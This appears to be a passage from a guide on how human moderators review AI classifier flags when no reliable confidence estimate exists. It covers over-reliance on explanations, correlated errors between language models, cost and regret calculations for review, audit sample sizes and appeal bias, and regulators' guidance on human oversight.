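Time pressure probably makes over-reliance worse, though none of these experiments compared reviewers with and without a quota. Warren and colleagues gave people up to five minutes per claim, yet only 55% and 57% of people in the two groups with explanations opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those without an explanation. A moderator with fifteen seconds has more reason to read the explanation instead of the conversation. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), which included an AI that deceived people, accuracy fell much less among those who watched the relevant part of the video themselves.

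A platform can test how explanations affect its own reviewers by adding flags already known to be right or wrong to the queue and showing the explanation to only half of the reviewers. It should count the wrong flags that reviewers uphold separately from the right ones they dismiss. The test should include enough wrong flags with high confidence scores to measure the effect on those separately.

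## What reviewers can do when no reliable estimate exists

A platform needs flags it already knows are right or wrong before it can test its reviewers, correct its classifier's scores or set a threshold for escalation. Until it has them, reviewers still have to decide what to do with each flag.

### Recognising that the estimate is missing

A reviewer has no reliable estimate if the classifier returns only a label, or a score that its vendor doesn't explain. The same is true if nobody has labelled a sample of flags in this language or on this forum, or if the rule is so new that all the existing labels follow an older one. Odd spellings and coded phrases are also a reason to doubt an estimate, because the writer may have adapted to the classifier since anyone last checked it. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews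 Meta's moderation decisions, describes a Polish post that Meta's automated systems missed. The post advocated suicide for transgender people through a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag and a phrase about curtains that hang themselves.

Changing the threshold can also make an old estimate unreliable. According to the Oversight Board, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove content from Israel and Gaza in 2023. An error rate measured on earlier removals would not have covered the lower-scoring posts that Meta then began to remove.

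Reviewers can't find out most of this on their own, so the review tool should show when someone last labelled flags of this kind and how many they labelled. If no one has labelled any, the tool should treat the confidence as missing.

Entering a missing score as 0.5 can cause errors, because the rest of the system will treat it as an estimate even if the reviewer meant "don't know". On a platform that removes posts scoring above 0.95 and reviews those between 0.6 and 0.95, a flag entered as 0.5 would get no review. The platform might also tell the user that about half of similar flags are wrong. Anyone who later measured the classifier's calibration would be mixing invented scores with real ones.

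Facebook (2021) told the Oversight Board that people would review content when the company was less confident in its automation. A platform with that policy needs a separate instruction for cases with no reliable confidence estimate, because a score that nobody has checked can still be high.

### The procedure

1. Read the post and the rule, and note a provisional decision before looking at the highlights.
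2. Look for missing context.
3. Reword or translate the post and see whether the flag holds.
4. Ask a model of a different family.
5. Treat the highlights as guesses, and test them by editing the post.
6. If the case is still open, choose a measure that someone can undo.
7. Record the classifier's confidence as unknown.

The first two steps are about the post, and the next three are about the classifier. A reviewer who can settle the case from the conversation doesn't need to know why the classifier flagged the post and can go straight to the last step. This saves time. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), notes that moderators working for subcontractors often have to judge a post within seconds. Software can run the third and fourth steps in advance, as long as it hides the results until the reviewer has recorded a decision.

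### Judging the post

A reviewer who has already seen "kill" in red will read the post as a possible threat. Deciding before seeing the explanation gives the reviewer an opinion to compare with the classifier's, although in the experiments many people still switched to wrong answers afterwards. The provisional decision can also be used later as a label that the explanation didn't influence.

Reviewers can often decide a case from its context. If "kill you" on the gaming forum is a reply to "rematch tonight?", the reviewer can dismiss the flag without knowing anything about the classifier. The person who wrote the post can also supply context. At the Oversight Board's suggestion, Meta let people who appeal a hate speech removal say what they had meant. It received more than seven million such appeals in February 2024. Eight in ten people who appealed used the option, and a third of those chose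 "it was a joke".

Anyone can claim to have been joking, so the reviewer should check the claim against the conversation. Moderators still seem to find users' explanations useful. In *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023), banned Reddit users had to answer questions about their behaviour before moderators saw their appeals. A moderator said afterwards that the answers gave the team context it could hardly get elsewhere. The experiment measured the moderators' workload but not whether their decisions became more accurate.

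### Testing the flag

Reviewers can reword or translate a post to see whether the flag depends on its wording or language. In a study by Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues, the classifier sent the English sentence "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim" to review but flagged the mixed Tamil and English version outright. A reviewer who saw both results would have good reason to doubt the flag. The study supports this step only for ready-made translations.

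The new version must keep the original meaning, which is difficult when the reviewer is unsure what that meaning is. A reviewer who rewords "kill you" as "beat you in the game" has already assumed that it was a joke. Correcting the spelling or translating literally is safer. If the flag then disappears, it probably depended on the wording, but if it stays, the reviewer has learned little, since a literal translation of a joke can still look like a threat.

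Models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model's opinion is less independent than it seems. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. On one dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right about 92% of the time on average, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

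If two models each have an error rate $e$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e)$$

The table applies this to a yes-or-no decision with $e = 0.08$.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84.6% | 88.8% |
| Both wrong | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Models disagree | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Chance that a shared verdict is wrong | 0.8% | 5.1% |

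Given the measured correlation between the two models' errors, a second model's agreement cuts the chance of a mistake only from 8% to about 5%. If the errors were independent, the chance would fall below 1%. Disagreement is more informative. When two equally accurate models disagree, each is wrong half the time, so the flag is worth reviewing carefully.

Choosing a different company doesn't help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Between leading models and small open ones it was only 0.07. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, and by the same kind of calculation their agreement would leave an error rate of about 5.5%. Adding more models also brings less than it seems to. The information in $n$ opinions with an average correlation $\bar\rho$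 is roughly that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. For ten opinions from small open models, with a correlation of 0.21, that is about 3.5.

Similar training may explain why models make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found strongly correlated errors among three companies' models on forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping internet data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible reasons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing the second model with a more accurate one may not make its errors more independent of the first model's. Neither paper measured errors on flags, so a platform should measure the correlation on its own content before it counts agreement between models as evidence.

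Highlights can suggest what to test. Suppose the toy classifier flags "kill you" at 0.88 and the tool highlights "kill". The reviewer replaces that word with "beat" to test whether the flag depends on it. The score falls to 0.35 and the flag disappears, so it does. The reviewer then tries "kill you in the next round", and the score stays at 0.88 because the classifier ignores the added words. The second edit is more useful because it shows that the classifier can't use the information that would settle the case.

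Neither edit shows whether the original post is a threat. An edited post may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the reviewer should try several natural edits instead of deleting words at random. None of the experiments on reviewers tested whether such edits improve their decisions.

### Acting on an open case

A platform can hide a post, put a warning screen over it or limit its sharing, and later undo any of these measures. It should not delete the account or count the flag towards a ban until a person has confirmed the violation. The Oversight Board warns that automated penalties can add up so fast that they disable accounts.

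Reversible measures still cause harm, since a post about tonight's protest is worth little if it reappears tomorrow. Meta restored a video of hostages taken on 7 October 2023 but kept it out of recommendations. The Oversight Board doubted that such restrictions are necessary or proportionate for posts that draw attention to human rights abuses. The Board also objects to demotions that users never hear about. A hidden post therefore needs a notice to the user and a deadline for review. Mild measures can also do too little. The Board considers a label insufficient for fake nude images of real people because the harm comes from sharing and viewing them.

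If reviewers record the confidence as unknown, the platform can find these cases later and reopen them if, for example, an audit shows that 40% of such flags were wrong. Reviewers should also record the steps they took. They should write "second model agreed", which others can weigh later, rather than make up a confidence of 0.9 from that agreement. The advice to record confidence as unknown and to prefer reversible measures is based on argument, not experiments.

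### Whether a review is worth its cost

A platform may not be able to review every flag of unknown reliability. Suppose a review costs 1 and a wrong flag that nobody corrects costs 5. If a share $p$ of the flags are wrong, acting on them without review costs $5p$ per flag. Reviewing them costs 1, if the reviewers are always right. Review therefore pays when

$$5p > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.20$$

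Whether review is worthwhile depends heavily on the costs assigned to reviews and errors. With the ratio of review cost to error cost that Bachar and colleagues used, 0.64, review would be worthwhile only above an error rate of 64%. A platform that also counts the harm to the person it wrongly removed will get a lower threshold.

The team doesn't know $p$, but it may be able to give a range. Suppose audits of similar flags elsewhere suggest that between 5% and 40% are wrong. An option's regret is how much more loss it causes than the option that would have been best at the true error rate. Under the minimax regret rule, the team picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In this example, each option's regret is largest at one end of the range.

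| Reviewers | Choice | Cost if 5% are wrong | Cost if 40% are wrong | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Act on the flag | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Always right | Review it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | Act on the flag | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | Review it | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 |

The rule favours review if reviewers are perfect, but it favours acting on the flag if they are wrong in 10% of cases, because their mistakes add $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ to the cost of every review. With these costs, acting on the flag becomes the better choice once reviewers are wrong more than 2.5% of the time, and the people in the moderation experiments made far more mistakes than that on hard posts. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from the research lab of the French data protection authority (CNIL), likewise warns that human intervention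 can make an automated system's results worse.

The second result depends on what counts as a mistake. The table assigns a loss of 5 to every reviewer error, whether the reviewer upholds a wrong flag or dismisses a right one. If the platform counts only wrong flags that reviewers uphold, and reviewers uphold one in ten wrong flags, the largest regret is about 0.78 for review and 0.80 for acting, so review is still slightly better.

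Minimax regret is also only one possible rule. A platform that wants to minimise its worst-case cost would review the flags in both halves of the table, since acting can cost 2 and reviewing never costs more than 1.5. Because the costs rise in a straight line with the error rate, minimax regret gives the same answer here as assuming an error rate of 22.5%, the middle of the range. If the team lowered the top of the range from 40% to 30%, the middle would fall to 17.5% and the rule would favour acting even with perfect reviewers. The team should therefore record how it chose the range.

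Harm from violations that stay up needs a separate calculation. Suppose hiding a harmless post until its review costs 0.5, and leaving a real threat visible for that time costs 20. If $q$ is the chance that the post is a real threat, hiding it pays when

$$20q > 0.5(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.024$$

The platform should then hide the post even if 97% of such flags are wrong. For minor spam, whose harm while it stays up is only 0.2, hiding is worthwhile only when $q$ is above 71%. The Oversight Board has taken a similar view of severe cases. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the Board said that content first assessed as a high-severity violation should be removed or hidden during further review, whoever posted it.

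### Building an estimate from random flags

An audit can replace the guessed range. The team draws flags at random from one language, one rule and a recent period. People then label them without seeing the score or the highlights. For a margin of error $w$ at 95% confidence, the number of labels needed is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

Since $p$ is unknown, the team plans with 0.5, a cautious assumption because it gives the largest sample. Once the labels are collected, the team replaces 0.5 with an estimate from them. A margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 96 labels, and a margin of 5 points requires 385.

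Suppose 29 of 96 flags turn out to be wrong. The estimated error rate is 30%, with a range of about 21% to 39%. If reviewers are perfect, the threshold for review is 20%. The whole range is above that, so the platform should review these flags and no longer needs the regret calculation. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 30%, which is inside the range, so the team needs more labels to decide.

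If the audit finds no errors, the formula isn't suitable, because it would give a margin of zero. The team can instead find the highest error rate compatible with a clean sample. If 5% of flags were wrong, the chance that 60 random flags would all be correct is $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. So if the team finds no errors in 60 random flags, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%.

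Auditors' mistakes can distort the measured error rate. If they mislabel 10% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones, a true error rate of 25% appears as $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1$, or 30%. Two people should label each flag independently, and a third should settle disagreements.

An audit soon recovers its cost. At the prices used above, 96 labels by one person cost 96. If 40% of the flags are wrong and the platform acts on all of them, it loses 1 per flag compared with perfect review, so its losses equal the cost of the audit after 96 flags. If 5% are wrong and it reviews all of them, it wastes 0.75 per flag, which adds up to the same amount after 128 flags. The audit's estimate goes out of date when the classifier, the rule or the content changes, so a small weekly sample is better than one large audit.

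### Unflagged posts and appeals

An audit of flags shows how many of them are wrong but not how many violations the classifier missed. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 100,000 posts, and 700 of those flags are right. If 1% of the other 99,000 posts break the rules, the classifier has missed 990 violations, more than the 700 it caught. The team can find this out only by labelling unflagged posts too.

Missed violations are rare among the unflagged posts, so this takes many more labels. Even if the team labels 300 unflagged posts and finds no violations, it can only conclude that the rate is below about 1%, which is still consistent with those 990 misses. The team can make better use of its labels by sampling more heavily from posts that users have reported. It must know each post's chance of selection to weight the results, and it must still sample some posts that nobody reported.

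Appeals are not a random audit of a classifier's flags, because people choose whether to appeal. An experiment by Atreja and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They randomly divided 880 banned users who had appealed into two groups. One group went through the usual appeal process, and the other had to fill in a form first. About 70% of the second group gave up.

| | Usual process | Form required |
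|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Share of seen appeals granted | 11% | 32% |

The users were assigned at random, so the bans in the two groups should have been about equally justified. The success rate of appeals still nearly tripled, because people whose first message suggested a strong case were more likely to finish the form. A platform that used the success rate as its error rate would have concluded that its moderators had become much worse. Moderators also lifted bans for people who showed that they now understood the rules, so a successful appeal didn't always mean that the ban was a mistake. Appeals against removals also provide no information about violations that the platform left up.

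Successful appeals can still reveal a faulty rule or a wrongly banned image. The Oversight Board describes a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer wrongly added to a list of banned images, so Meta's software removed it everywhere. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% succeeded, but the image stayed on the list until the Board took up the case. A platform should check any rule or image whose removals are overturned this often, even though the percentage doesn't give the error rate of its other removals.

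### Published guidance

The most detailed guidance is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which is for the EU's own institutions and isn't specific to content moderation. It recommends that organisations periodically test how operators decide without the system, record every override, and have more than one person independently check high-impact decisions. It also recommends inserting artificial anomalies, where this harms nobody, to test whether operators notice them.

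The EDPS recommends auditing a defined share of decisions, for example 10%, with both positive and negative outcomes. Including both is sound, but a fixed percentage is a poor way to set the sample size, because the margin of error depends much more on the number of labels than on the share of decisions labeled. Ten percent of 200 flags is 20 labels, which gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, while 10% of a million flags is 100,000 labels, far more than reviewers need.

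The checklist also recommends displaying confidence scores with the system's outputs, but gives no advice for scores that nobody has checked. A platform that followed this recommendation would show the gaming forum's reviewers 0.88 next to every joke. Another item recommends a formal process for resolving disagreements between a person and a "high-confidence" system. Reviewers who correctly dismissed the jokes would keep triggering that process. In its 2025 paper, the EDPS does warn that explanations may not expose a model's limits in unusual cases, where human oversight matters most.

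Regulators also insist that human reviewers have a real influence on decisions. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), cites European guidelines under which a decision is still fully automated if a person routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result. A heavy workload can lead reviewers to do this even when they have the authority to disagree. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments. Many employees passed on its debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. A seven-step procedure would fail in the same way if the platform still gave reviewers only fifteen seconds per post.

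For platforms, the clearest recommendation on audits comes from the Oversight Board, which told Meta to continuously analyse a statistically representative sample of its automated removals and reverse the mistakes it found. Meta reported that it had done so, but the Board said in a later decision that Meta had not published information to demonstrate this. In another case, Facebook acknowledged that it keeps separate error rates for moderators and automation but refused to give them to the Board. The Board could see how many posts Facebook had restored, but noted that this doesn't provide the detail of an internal audit.
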